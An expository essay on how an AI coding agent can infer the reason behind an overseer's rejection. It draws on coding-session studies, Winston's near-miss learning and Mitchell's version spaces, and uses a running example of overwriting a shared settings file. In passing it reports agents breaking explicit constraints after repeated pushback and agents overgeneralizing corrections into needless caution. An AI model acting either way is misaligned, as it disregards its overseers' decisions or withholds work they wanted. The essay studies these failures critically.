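# Inferring the reason behind a rejection when humans correct an AI agent

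## What a rejection tells an agent and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model with tools, that can take actions such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Most agents work under some human review. The reviewer, or overseer, can allow or reject an action, and rejections are one of the main ways an agent can learn what the overseer wants. But a rejection is rather limited evidence, because the overseer has judged only one action on one occasion, and the agent has to infer from it how the overseer would judge actions it hasn't proposed yet. Inferring a general rule from a few judged examples is an old problem in psychology and machine learning, and coding agents now face it many times a day.

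Suppose someone asks a coding agent to tidy a software project. The project has a settings file full of dead entries, and the agent proposes to overwrite it with a cleaned-up version. The file is in a folder that several colleagues share, there is no backup, and the agent hasn't consulted anyone who uses the folder. The overseer clicks "reject".

Here are six reasons that would explain the click, with what each would mean for four later actions.

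| Possible reason | Overwrite a private scratch file, no backup, without asking | Add a new file to the shared folder, without asking | Back up the shared file, then overwrite it without asking | Overwrite the shared file with no backup, after colleagues agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It overwrote a file | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| It changed a shared folder | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
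| It replaced something with no backup | forbidden | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| It changed files without asking | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| It overwrote a shared file without asking | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| It overwrote a shared file with no backup | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

No two rows match. Other combinations of the four features would also fit the click, so the number of candidate reasons grows quickly as features are added. The reason may also lie outside the four features. Perhaps the overseer wanted to keep the dead entries, had no time to check the change before a release, or clicked the wrong button.

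If the overseer was paying attention, the click shows that this action was unacceptable in this setting. The agent can then drop any rule that would have allowed the action, such as "any change is allowed if it serves the task". But the agent is still far from knowing which of the six rows to act on.

A *rejection* is any signal that an output or action is unacceptable. A *correction* is a rejection that comes with something more, such as a replacement, an edit or a comment. The *reason* is the feature, or set of features, that led the overseer to reject this particular output or action. The *principle* is the general rule the overseer holds, and the reason is one application of it. Suppose an overseer believes that nobody should destroy a colleague's work beyond recovery, and rejects an action because the agent was about to overwrite a shared file with no backup. The same principle forbids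 deleting a colleague's only copy of an unfinished branch (a separate line of work on the code), even though that overwrites no file. An agent can therefore identify the reason correctly and still miss much of what the principle covers.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) turned 89 recorded coding sessions into simulated users to predict how the same person would respond to a different agent. The simulator keeps a list of what the user wanted, the criteria by which the user accepted or rejected work, and the conditions under which each demand arises. If the real user complained about a premature commit (a change saved to the project's history), the simulated one complains only when the new agent also commits too early. Kim and colleagues then replayed each session with one agent told to avoid whatever the user had pushed back on and another told to repeat it. The first agent should do better,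 and its win rate was 66.3% with this simulator. With a simulator that followed a script of the user's recorded messages, it was 55.6%, which is within the range of chance. Two other simulators had the same criteria but did not track when each one applied, and they did no better than the script. Neither the user's words nor a list of criteria alone was enough to tell the two agents apart reliably. Kim and colleagues also worked from whole sessions, including later messages that an agent would not have when it first meets a rejection.

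### The forms a rejection takes

Overseers can reject an agent's action in several ways, and some leave far fewer possible reasons for the rejection than others. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models, describes a single interface that includes most of these ways. The agent pauses before it uses a tool, and the person can approve, approve with changes, reject, suggest an alternative, or redirect the agent to something else.

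The simplest rejection is a plain no. In one of the documentation's code samples, the agent receives the fixed sentence "User denied this action" whatever the person's reason, so all six reasons in the table remain possible.

The timing of an interruption can also suggest the reason for it. If the overseer lets the agent read and plan but stops it as it starts to write, the problem is probably in the writing. In *SWE-chat*, a Stanford study of recorded coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that leaving planning mode made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. People often wait for the plan and then stop the agent before it changes any code. One user asked for an update to a README file, interrupted when the agent began running installation commands instead, and resent the request word for word.

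An interruption doesn't always mean the agent did something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by apparent reason. In 32% the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. In 7% the person had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. An agent that treated these last two groups as complaints about its work would be learning from noise.

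A replacement is an acceptable output that the overseer supplies or approves instead, and the agent can compare it with the rejected one. Say the overseer saves the cleaned-up settings under a new name in the same shared folder, without asking anyone. Then changing the shared folder cannot have been the problem by itself, and neither can changing files without asking. Overwriting may still have been the problem, alone or in some combination. In a similar case in Anthropic's documentation, the agent wants to delete files and the person asks for a compressed archive instead. That request is consistent with an objection to losing the contents, but it doesn't show whether deletion would be fine once an archive exists.

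An edit is a replacement that stays close to the original. Here the overseer might change the proposed command so that it copies the old file first, and leave the rest alone. Only two of the six candidate reasons would still fit: the agent replaced something with no backup, or it overwrote a shared file with no backup. The edit doesn't settle whether the objection also covers private files. However, according to the same documentation, when a person approves an action with changes, Claude sees the result of the altered action but isn't told that anyone altered it, so the most informative correction in the set can look to the agent like an approval.

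A comment such as "careful, other people use this folder" draws attention to one feature without showing what would have been acceptable. A stated reason, such as "you didn't keep a backup", names the feature outright, but the overseer may still mean every file, shared files, or the files in this project. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns corrections into lasting rules, and distinguishes corrections that express a general expectation from those that hold only for a particular project or situation. The system does not create an active rule from feedback whose meaning or scope it cannot resolve.

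People who review agents' work remotely often reject it without giving a reason. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 545 from five coding agents and 109 from humans. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers either merge or close. The researchers found no explanation for 67.9% of the rejections, and unexplained rejections were nearly as common for humans (62.4%) as for agents (69.0%).

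Other counts are lower. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) leaves 33.1% of 353 rejected agent pull requests unexplained, and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 38.8% closed without feedback. The samples and methods differ. The 33.1% comes from an analysis that also accepted failing tests or a duplicate submission as evidence of what went wrong. An agent could use such evidence too, but it might blame a failing test that the reviewer never looked at. An agent can learn nothing about its code from some closures. Nakashima and colleagues found one author who had opened a pull request just to see how the agent would handle the task.

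### Too narrow and too broad

Suppose the overseer rejected the settings change because it overwrote a shared file without a backup. The agent could draw a lesson that is too narrow or too broad. If it learns only "do not overwrite this settings file", it can still overwrite a shared deployment script or delete the settings file, again without a backup. If it learns "do not overwrite files", it stops saving edits to its own working copies or asks permission for each one, and the tidying the overseer wanted does not get done.

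*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, warns its models against the same two errors, asking them to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one may be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. The document also treats excess caution as a real drawback. On that view, always drawing the broadest lesson from a rejection is not a safe default, because the agent would also stop doing useful things.

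The narrow error is easier to see in data because it leads to another bad action that someone can reject. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns that developers visibly objected to. After a session with at least one such breakdown, the chance of another in the next session on the same project was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without one. Hard projects and exacting developers would produce some of that gap even if the agents had no trouble learning. Tang and colleagues also found agents breaking explicit constraints after repeated pushback, which suggests that an agent may learn the right lesson but not act on it.

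Zhou and colleagues took 29 preferences from real corrections and tested six models on later tasks where those preferences applied. Models that retrieved past corrections through the memory system Mem0 still violated 57.5% of the preferences. Even when the researchers gave the models the whole list of rules in plain language, the models violated 45.0% of them, so a repeated fault is weak evidence that the agent inferred the wrong reason for a correction.

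Applying a correction too broadly leaves fewer traces, because logs of pushback record objections to what an agent did, and users can't object to an action they don't know it gave up. Over-asking does sometimes show up in the logs. The broken constraints that Tang and colleagues list include requests to stop asking for confirmation. To measure overgeneralization properly, researchers have to test the agent on cases that the correction was never meant to cover.

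### How often people push back on coding agents

Baumann and colleagues have the best data on how often users push back on or interrupt a coding agent, and how often the agent asks for clarification. The September 2026 version of their dataset holds almost 18,000 real sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts. They calculated the oversight rates from Claude Code sessions alone, which make up about 69% of the data. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns, for a combined 50.2%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

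A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, did the labelling. For each prompt that was not an interruption it received the conversation so far and chose one of four labels:

- *Correction*: the user supplies missing context, clears up a misunderstanding or changes direction ("you changed the wrong file").
- *Rejection*: the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what to do instead ("undo that"). This is narrower than the sense defined above, and amounts to a bare refusal.
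- *Failure report*: the output does not work ("same error, try again").
- *Non-pushback*: everything else.

Baumann and colleagues report the first three as a single rate, so the 46% does not show how many users said what was wrong. The categories also don't cleanly separate dissatisfaction with the agent's work from new requests. "Actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction even if the agent did nothing wrong and the user had a new idea. "Change the button color to blue" counts as routine iteration, though the user may well have disliked the old color.

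Two human annotators agreed on 88.9% of 90 test prompts. The model did less well on 100 prompts with agreed human labels, choosing the right one of four categories 67% of the time and correctly judging whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored somewhat higher on both, but the researchers chose the cheaper model because every label required reading a long transcript. With a 21% error rate, a measured pushback share of 46% could mean a true share of 25% if every mistake were a false alarm, or 67% if every mistake were a miss. The errors presumably cancel to some degree, but "roughly half" is about as precise as the estimate can be.

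The sample is skewed because it covers only developers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire.io and chose to publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and none include private company code. In an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, pushback and interruptions together made up 44% of turns, compared with 50% in the newer data. The rates hold fairly steady from January to September within the newer data, so the rise probably reflects a change in the sample more than a change in behavior.

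The 3% figure for clarifying questions may not hold for Claude Code in general. Anthropic analyzed 500,000 of its own sessions and found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and Baumann and colleagues call their much lower rate surprising. In the sessions they studied, the agent mostly learned that something was wrong when the user said so.

Users often reject an agent's work without saying so. Excluding sessions in which humans wrote all the committed code, people deleted 29.8% of agent-written lines before committing. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not come back in any form. The dataset omits sessions whose output the user abandoned completely. An agent that treats silence as approval will count much discarded work as accepted.

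## Near misses: learning from one small difference

When an overseer rejects an output and supplies a replacement, the agent can compare the two, and whatever was wrong with the first should lie in the difference between them. Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, built a program around this idea for his 1970 thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, and described it again in a 1975 book chapter. The program learned what counts as an arch, a table or a house from a few scenes made of children's blocks.

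It relied heavily on *near misses*, which are examples that the teacher rejects but that differ from an acceptable one in very few features, ideally one. For instance, if a teacher pushes an arch's two uprights together and says it is no longer an arch, the learner can infer that the uprights need a gap between them. Being told that a bowl of soup is not an arch teaches the learner almost nothing, because the soup differs from an arch in so many ways.

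### How the program learned "arch"

The program compared structural descriptions of scenes. Each description is a network in which the nodes are blocks and each labeled link is a relation between two blocks, such as "supports" or "touches". In the simplest arch, two upright blocks support a third lying across them. The description leaves out the blocks' height and material.

The teacher first shows the program one arch, and the program stores the description of that arch as its model. Each later scene goes through the same loop:

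1. Build a description of the scene.
2. Match it to the model, pairing each block in the scene with the block in the model that it most likely corresponds to.
3. List the differences, meaning the links and properties on which the two descriptions disagree.
4. Change the model to fit the teacher's label, "arch" or "not an arch".

*A survey of induction algorithms for machine learning* (Porter, 1983) gives pseudocode for the loop, which runs until the teacher is satisfied with the model.

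In *Lecture 15* of his MIT course on artificial intelligence, Winston took students through two near misses. The first has the same three blocks, but the uprights no longer support the third. The teacher says that this is not an arch. The program compares the new description with its model and finds that the only difference is the missing "supports" links, so it changes "supports" in the model to "must support". This rule is called *require-link*. The program then rejects any structure without those links.

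In the second near miss, the third block is back on top, but the uprights are touching. The scene now has a pair of "touches" links that the model lacks, so the program adds "must not touch" to the model. This is the *forbid-link* rule. The program thus turns a feature missing from the rejected scene into a requirement and an extra feature into a prohibition. Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) describes the same lesson with the two near misses in the opposite order, and the program ends up with the same two conditions.

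Positive examples loosen the model so that it matches more structures, whereas near misses make it match fewer. If the top block has always been white and the teacher now presents an arch with a red top, the program changes the model to allow red or white (*extend-set*). If the teacher then shows a blue top, and blocks come only in these three colors, the program lets the top be any color (*drop-link*). If a wedge can replace the brick on top, the program looks for the smallest category it knows that contains both (*climb-tree*). In Minsky and Papert's account that category is "prism", and a pyramid on top would make the program widen it to "object".

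Porter points out that positive examples can differ from the model in any number of ways, but negative ones can't. Suppose a structure has a new color, a new shape on top and a new position. If the teacher says it is still an arch, none of those changes ruined it, so the program can relax all three conditions at once. If the teacher says it is not an arch, at least one of the changes ruined it, but the program can't tell which.

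### Why one difference is enough

Suppose an overseer accepts one output and rejects another, and the verdicts depend only on features the agent can describe. At least one difference between the outputs must matter, or the overseer would have judged them alike. If the outputs differ in only one way, the agent has found the reason for the rejection. With *n* differences, the overseer may have objected to any one of them or to any combination, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 possibilities. That is 7 for three differences and 1,023 for ten.

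Programmers use the same reasoning to find faults. The textbook chapter *Testing and debugging of artificial intelligence programs* recommends looking for pairs of very similar cases where a program gets one right and the other wrong, because the cause of the error must lie in the small difference between them.

Winston mostly avoided the problem of several differences by expecting the teacher to supply only near misses as negative examples. When an example had more than one difference, the program ranked them by importance and acted on the top one. If a later example contradicted that choice, the program went back and tried another.

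*Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System* (Barnwell, 2018), an MIT thesis that Winston supervised, takes a stricter approach. Its program, STUDENT, learns concepts such as revenge from short English sentences. The teacher starts with "Mary's harming Sue leads to Sue's harming Mary", then gives two more positive examples with other people in the two roles, after which the program accepts anyone in either role. But it still counts a case where Sue harms Mary accidentally as revenge. The teacher says this is wrong, and since "accidentally" is the only thing that doesn't fit, the program rules out accidental harm. If no single change to the model would make an example fit, whether the example is positive or negative, STUDENT learns nothing from it and reports this to the teacher.

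An agent that receives a messy correction has the same choice between guessing the most likely reason and admitting that it can't tell. With Winston's approach, the agent learns more from each example but depends on later examples to expose a wrong guess. An agent that wrongly stops doing something may never get such an example, because the overseer doesn't see the actions it no longer proposes. That seems a good reason to prefer Barnwell's rule when a wrong guess would apply broadly or have serious consequences.

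Even a perfect near miss shows only that a feature matters when everything else stays the same. So the backup edit to the shared settings file didn't show whether private files need a backup too. Winston's program applied "must support" to every arch despite this limit.

### What the program needed from its teacher

The program treated every label as true. In the lecture, Winston lists trust among the conditions for learning, meaning that students have to presume the teacher isn't lying to them. A single wrong label could add a false requirement to the model, and Porter describes the program as highly sensitive to noise.

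The teacher also had to choose examples well, which according to Porter meant knowing what the program's model currently contained, what it should eventually contain, and how the program revised it. Barnwell adds that teachers should avoid examples with coincidental features. A square is a bad first example of a rectangle because the student may conclude that all sides must be equal.

Finally, the examples had to come in a sensible order. The program kept only one model and did not check each revision against earlier examples, so the same examples in another order could produce a different concept. Minsky and Papert warn that a bad order can mislead the program permanently and the teacher may have to go back or start again.

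Overseers who correct an agent meet few of these conditions. They react to whatever the agent happens to do, usually without knowing what it has inferred so far, and they have a project to finish. Some of their interruptions aren't complaints about the work. Unlike a teacher, who constructs near misses on purpose, an overseer produces one only when changing a single thing happens to be the easiest way to fix the output.

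### Minimal edits and complete rewrites

In a correction, the rejected output and its replacement form the pair. Developers also use such pairs, called preference pairs, to train language models. The negative example comes before the positive one, but the comparison works the same way. Its usefulness depends on how much the replacement changes.

In the settings example, the minimal edit was to copy the old file first. But the overseer could also discard the command, get the colleagues' agreement, and save the cleaned-up settings as a new file in a private folder, leaving the original unchanged.

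| | Overwrites a file | Changes the shared folder | Replaces something with no backup | Acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected command | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimal edit | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Complete rewrite | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |

The edit changes only the backup, so it yields what Winston calls a require-link, in this case a rule that the agent must have a backup before it overwrites this kind of file. The rewrite changes all four features. All six candidate reasons for the original rejection forbid the agent's command and allow the rewrite, so the rewrite narrows down the reason no further than a plain "no" would.

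The agent has an example of acceptable work, but it could easily learn the wrong thing from it. If it treats every part of the rewrite as a requirement, it will consult colleagues and use a private folder each time it tidies a file. That is a lot of extra work when the overseer may only have wanted a copy of the old settings.

Real edits will often fall between these extremes. An overseer who adds the backup step might also fix a typo in a comment and rename a variable. Strictly, any one or more of these three differences could be the reason for the rejection, which gives seven possibilities. A ranking like Winston's would help, since few people reject a command because of a typo in a comment.

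### Finding near misses in past examples

Many rejections come with no replacement. An agent could then search its history for an accepted action that closely resembles the rejected one. Suppose the overseer rejects the settings change without comment, but last week allowed the agent to overwrite a shared deployment script after backing it up. Comparing the two actions points to the missing backup, much as the minimal edit did. But the files also differ, and the overseer may care more about one than the other.

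*Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) describes a program that finds near misses this way. A person draws a scene in a program called CogSketch and labels the objects. CogSketch works out spatial relations such as "above" and "touches directly", and suggests others for the person to confirm. The learning program then stores the examples of each concept and merges similar ones into generalizations.

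When a rejected example arrives, the program retrieves the most similar accepted example or generalization from memory. When an accepted example arrives, it looks for a similar rejected one. If the similarity score reaches 0.75, the program aligns the two descriptions part by part and turns the differences into hypotheses. Facts that hold only in the accepted example become possible requirements, and facts that hold only in the rejected example become possible reasons to exclude.

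Pairs found this way can differ in more than one respect. In one case the accepted arch had a wedge on top, while the false arch had a brick on top and touching uprights. The program treats every difference in a near miss as important, so it formed the hypotheses that arches need a wedge and that their uprights must not touch. It dropped the wedge hypothesis after merging the example with another arch that had a brick on top, but kept the one about the uprights.

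McLure and colleagues tested the program on 44 sketches of six concepts: arches, bridges, triangles, squares, and the bones of arms and legs. Sixteen of the sketches were false arches, triangles or squares that closely resembled real ones. In each of four rounds, the program trained on 33 sketches and classified the other 11, so that every sketch was tested once. McLure and colleagues ran the program both with near-miss analysis and without it, when it judged by similarity alone.

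| | Correct | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 79% | 8 | 1 |
| With near-miss analysis | 86% | 2 | 4 |

The overall gain is three sketches out of 44, and McLure and colleagues report significance tests comparing each version with chance, not with the other version. The change in the kind of error is more interesting. Similarity alone accepted false arches because they look so much like real ones. Near-miss analysis rejected most of these and could also give a reason, such as that two particular blocks touch. But some of its conditions were too strict, so it also rejected more genuine examples.

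An agent that learned like this would repeat fewer rejected actions, but would also avoid some that the overseer would have allowed. McLure and colleagues expect further training to loosen the strict conditions, as it did with the wedge. An agent would get that training only if it sometimes tried an action it had ruled out, or if the overseer demonstrated one.

### The choice of features

The main objection to learning from near misses is that the number of differences depends on how someone chose to describe the examples. In Winston's first near miss, the uprights no longer support the top block. Two links disappear from the description, and Winston counts them as one kind of difference. But the top block has also moved and is probably closer to the ground. If the description had included height and position, the scene would have differed from the arch in several ways and would not have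 been a clean near miss, so Winston did part of the learning himself when he chose what to describe.

Minsky and Papert acknowledge the problem. They write that support and contact should matter more than color in building with blocks, but that another activity may need other priorities, and that learning with the wrong ones will be slow or mistaken. They also note that the finished model has no explicit idea of the opening under an arch. A child who wants to drive a toy car through the arch cares mainly about that opening. The program has only the rule "must not touch", which gives the right answer for these scenes but would not rule out an arch with a third block standing in the gap.

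McLure and colleagues partly answer the objection by having software compute many of the relations, which leaves them less room to tailor the descriptions to the result they want. Still, a person labeled the objects and confirmed some of the relations, and the sketches contained no information about goals or causes. McLure and colleagues also concede that their program may learn unrealistically fast because it has fewer distracting details to process than people do.

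Coding agents face the same difficulty when they compare a command with its edited version, because a small change to the text can have several effects. In a Unix shell, ">" replaces the contents of a file and ">>" adds to the end of it. If an overseer adds one character to change ">" to ">>" in a command that writes to a settings file, the old settings stay in the file, the file grows, and obsolete entries remain. Another overseer might rewrite the whole script in a different programming language and add a backup step, changing every line but perhaps only one thing they care about. The agent therefore has to compare what the two versions do as well as how they are written.

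A language model can describe far more features than Winston's program could, so it is less likely to lack the feature that matters, but it will also find more differences between any two examples. Even the simple backup edit creates a new file, takes up disk space and makes the job slightly slower. The agent needs some prior sense of what people usually object to in order to rule these out as reasons for the change.

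## Keeping track of every reason that still fits

Winston's program kept one model of an arch and revised it after each example, so an early wrong guess could mislead it. A more cautious learner keeps every rule that fits all the examples so far. *Version Spaces*, by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1977), presented an algorithm that does this without backtracking, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. The *version space* is the set of remaining rules. For an agent whose work an overseer has rejected, it is the set of reasons that could still explain the rejection.

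### Sixteen candidates

The rejected settings change had four features: it overwrote a file, it changed a shared folder, it left no backup, and the agent hadn't asked anyone. A candidate reason is any set of these features, and it means that an action is unacceptable when all the features in the set are present. Each feature is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates. They range from the full set, which forbids only actions with all four features, to the empty set, which has no conditions and so forbids every action.

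One candidate is more general than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and more. "No backup" is more general than "shared folder and no backup". Neither "shared folder" nor "no backup" is more general than the other, because each forbids actions that the other allows.

Mitchell's algorithm, *candidate elimination*, uses this ordering to avoid listing every candidate. It stores only the most specific candidates that still fit (the specific boundary) and the most general ones (the general boundary). Every candidate between the two boundaries also fits, which Mitchell proves in a later textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. Such a candidate is at least as general as one on the specific boundary, so it forbids every action the overseer rejected. It is also no more general than one on the general boundary, so it allows every action the overseer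 accepted.

The concept to learn here is "unacceptable action", so rejections are the positive examples. After each verdict the algorithm updates both boundaries:

- *After a rejection*, it deletes any candidate on the general boundary that would have allowed the action. On the specific boundary, it drops just enough conditions for each candidate to forbid the action.
- *After an acceptance*, it deletes any candidate on the specific boundary that would have forbidden the action. On the general boundary, it adds just enough conditions for each candidate to allow the action. If it can do this in several ways, it keeps every version that still fits the earlier rejections.

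In this full run, "no backup" now covers deleting something as well as replacing it, so an action can have that feature without overwriting a file.

| Action | Verdict | Specific boundary | General boundary | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the shared settings file, no backup, without asking | rejected | all four features | no conditions | 16 |
| Do the same after making a backup | accepted | all four features | no backup | 8 |
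| Overwrite a private scratch file, no backup, without asking | accepted | all four features | shared folder, no backup | 4 |
| Overwrite the shared file, no backup, after colleagues agree | rejected | overwrites, shared folder, no backup | shared folder, no backup | 2 |
| Delete an old shared file, no backup, after colleagues agree | rejected | shared folder, no backup | shared folder, no backup | 1 |

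The first rejection rules out no candidates, because the action has all four features and so every candidate forbids it. By the last row, the boundaries have met at a single rule, which forbids any change to the shared folder that leaves no backup, whether or not it overwrites anything.

The same five verdicts would leave the same candidate in any order. Young, Plotkin and Linz proved this in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task* for a closely related method, applied to the kind of material Winston had used. They also showed that only positive examples move the lower bound and only negative examples move the upper bound, which explains why Winston's program needed both.

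### How much each verdict removes

An acceptance removes every candidate that would have forbidden the action, which means every set made up entirely of features the action has. If the action has three of the four features, there are 2³ = 8 such sets.

| Accepted action | Features it lacks | Candidates removed | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same overwrite, with a backup | 1 | 8 | 8 |
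| A new file in the shared folder, without asking | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| A new file in a private folder, without asking | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| A new file in a private folder, after asking | 4 | 1 | 15 |

The backup edit, a near miss, halves the list of candidates, while the complete rewrite removes only the candidate that forbids everything. The difference grows with the number of features. With ten features, the agent starts with 1,024 candidates. A near miss removes 512 of them, and a complete rewrite still removes only one.

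A second rejection, by contrast, removes more candidates the less the two rejected actions have in common. If the overseer also rejects an action whose only listed feature is the missing backup, only the candidates "no backup" and "everything" remain. An agent therefore learns most from an accepted action that closely resembles the rejected one, or from another rejected action that hardly resembles it. But the inference from two rejections assumes that the same rule explains both, and an overseer can easily dislike two actions for unrelated reasons.

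### Why the agent has to assume something

The list had only 16 entries because the agent assumed that the overseer's rule is a set of features that must all be present. Each action can have or lack each feature, so there are 16 possible actions. Without that assumption, the agent would have to consider every way of sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The first rejection eliminates the half that would have allowed the settings change, leaving 32,768.

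For any action the overseer hasn't judged, each remaining way of sorting that forbids it has a counterpart that allows it and is otherwise identical. So 16,384 forbid it and 16,384 allow it, and the agent knows no more about it than before. More verdicts don't help, because even after the overseer has judged 15 of the 16 actions, two ways of sorting remain, one that forbids the last action and one that allows it.

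Mitchell's chapter draws the general conclusion that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything it hasn't seen. It defines a learner's *inductive bias* as the smallest set of assumptions that would turn its guesses about new cases into valid deductions from the examples. For candidate elimination, the only assumption is that the true rule is in the set of rules it considers. A survey by Gordon and desJardins cites an earlier, looser definition of Mitchell's, in which a bias is anything besides fit with the examples that favors one generalization over another. A preference for short rules would count as a bias under that definition.

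The chapter compares three learners whose biases differ in strength. The one with the weakest bias only memorizes verdicts, so with rejections it would avoid repeating a rejected action but make no prediction about new ones. Candidate elimination classifies a new action only when all the candidate rules that still fit the verdicts agree. Find-S, which has the strongest bias, always adopts the most specific rule that fits and treats every case outside that rule as a negative.

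Find-S can make an agent reckless or timid, depending on which concept it learns. If the concept is "unacceptable action", the agent allows itself anything that the rejections don't clearly forbid. If the concept is "acceptable action", it refuses anything that the acceptances don't clearly cover.

Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, measured the strength of a bias by the size of the largest group of cases that the available rules can sort in every possible way. A smaller number means a stronger bias. For the 16 actions, the number is 16 if any rule is allowed and 4 if only the 16 candidates are allowed.

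The assumption behind the 16 candidates is slightly weaker than it looks. If a condition could also require a feature to be absent, there would be 82 rules, including one that forbids nothing, but the first rejection would still narrow them to the same 16. The strong part of the assumption is that a rule applies only when all its conditions hold.

### Background knowledge as a bias

Agents usually know a lot about their work before anyone rejects it. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes how a learner can use such knowledge to generalize from a single example. The learner starts with the example, an abstract definition of the concept, rules about how the domain works, and a list of terms that the learned rule may use. It proves from the domain rules that the example meets the definition. Then it works back through the proof to find the conditions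 under which every step would still hold.

One example of the method is learning when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, stacking is safe if the lower object isn't fragile or the upper one is lighter. The learner is given an example of a red box, with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, on a blue end table. The domain rules define weight as volume times density and assume that an end table weighs 5 unless there is other information. So the box weighs 0.1, which is less than 5, and this proves the stack is safe. The proof doesn't use the colors, so the learner leaves them out and concludes that anything whose volume times density is below 5 can safely go on an end table. A learner that only compared examples would have had to try a vast number of simpler features before it considered volume times density.

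Suppose the coding agent knows that overwriting a file with no backup destroys its contents, that colleagues rely on the files in a shared folder, and that the overseer objects to destroying things colleagues rely on. From these facts, the agent can explain the rejection with three of the four features, leaving out "without asking." Mitchell and colleagues suggest running candidate elimination on examples generalized in this way. The specific boundary would then start with three conditions, so the first rejection would leave 8 candidates instead of 16, and the backup edit would leave 4 instead of 8.

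The weak point is the third fact, the overseer's principle. Explanation-based generalization requires the learner to already have a definition of the concept, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the method only derives what follows from what the learner already knows. An agent facing a rejection usually has to guess the principle. If it guesses that colleagues expect to be asked before anyone changes their folder, it can explain the same rejection with "shared folder" and "without asking", and the explanation no longer includes the backup. Either explanation would look convincing, and an agent that settled on the wrong one would discard the right candidate.

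The method also applies only to cases that the same proof covers. The explanation about overwriting doesn't extend to deleting a colleague's unfinished branch, which needs its own proof. An agent could find that second proof before anyone objected, but only if it already had the right principle.

Mitchell and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect a complete set of domain rules for most real tasks. They think an incomplete set can still help by separating plausible features from implausible ones. For example, a company's cash on hand might be relevant to whether its stock doubles in a year, but its president's middle initial probably isn't. This weaker use seems better for a coding agent. The agent can use background knowledge to dismiss a renamed variable as the reason for a rejection, but it should wait for more evidence before choosing between "no backup" and "without asking".

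### When no candidate is left

Now suppose the overseer has two separate rules. The agent must not touch the shared folder, and it must not replace anything without a backup. Breaking either rule is enough for a rejection.

After the first rejection, the agent makes a backup but still overwrites the shared file, and the overseer rejects that too. The agent then overwrites a private file with no backup and gets another rejection. The three rejected actions share only two features, overwriting a file and not asking, so four candidates survive: either feature alone, both together, and the empty set. Next, the agent backs up a private file and overwrites it without asking, and the overseer accepts. All four candidates forbid that action, so none remain.

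An agent that trusted its list would never reach the fourth step, because after the third rejection every candidate forbids the double fix.

The list ended up empty because none of the 16 candidates can express "or". Mitchell's chapter gives a similar case. Someone enjoys a sport on sunny or cloudy days but not on rainy ones, and no candidate rule fits all three correct examples. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) proposed a framework in which the learner extends its rule language when that language can't describe a concept. Here the agent could allow rules that combine the four features with "and" and "or" in any way. There are 167 such rules, not counting the one that forbids nothing.

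| Rules the agent considers | After the first rejection | If the overseer then accepts the version with a backup | After the four verdicts in the either-or case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed features must be present | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Any mix of "and" and "or" | 167 | 19 | 50 |
| No restriction | 32,768 | 16,384 | 4,096 |

The larger language avoids the collapse, and the right rule is among the 50 that remain, but the agent now has far more rules left to choose between. The near miss still removes 148 of the 167 rules in this language, because under all of them, taking a bad feature away never makes an action worse. With no restriction on the rules, it removes half, as any verdict would. Near misses are therefore especially informative only to a learner that already assumes something about the rule.

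### Wrong and inconsistent verdicts

A mistaken verdict can leave the agent with a wrong rule, which can do more damage than a collapse. In the earlier five-verdict run, the true rule was "shared folder and no backup". If the overseer misclicks on the second action and rejects the version with a backup, the algorithm immediately deletes the true rule, because that rule would have allowed the action. The other four verdicts, all correct, then narrow the list to one candidate, "changes the shared folder". Because this rule fits all the evidence, the agent has no sign that anything went wrong, and it will avoid even harmless additions to the folder.

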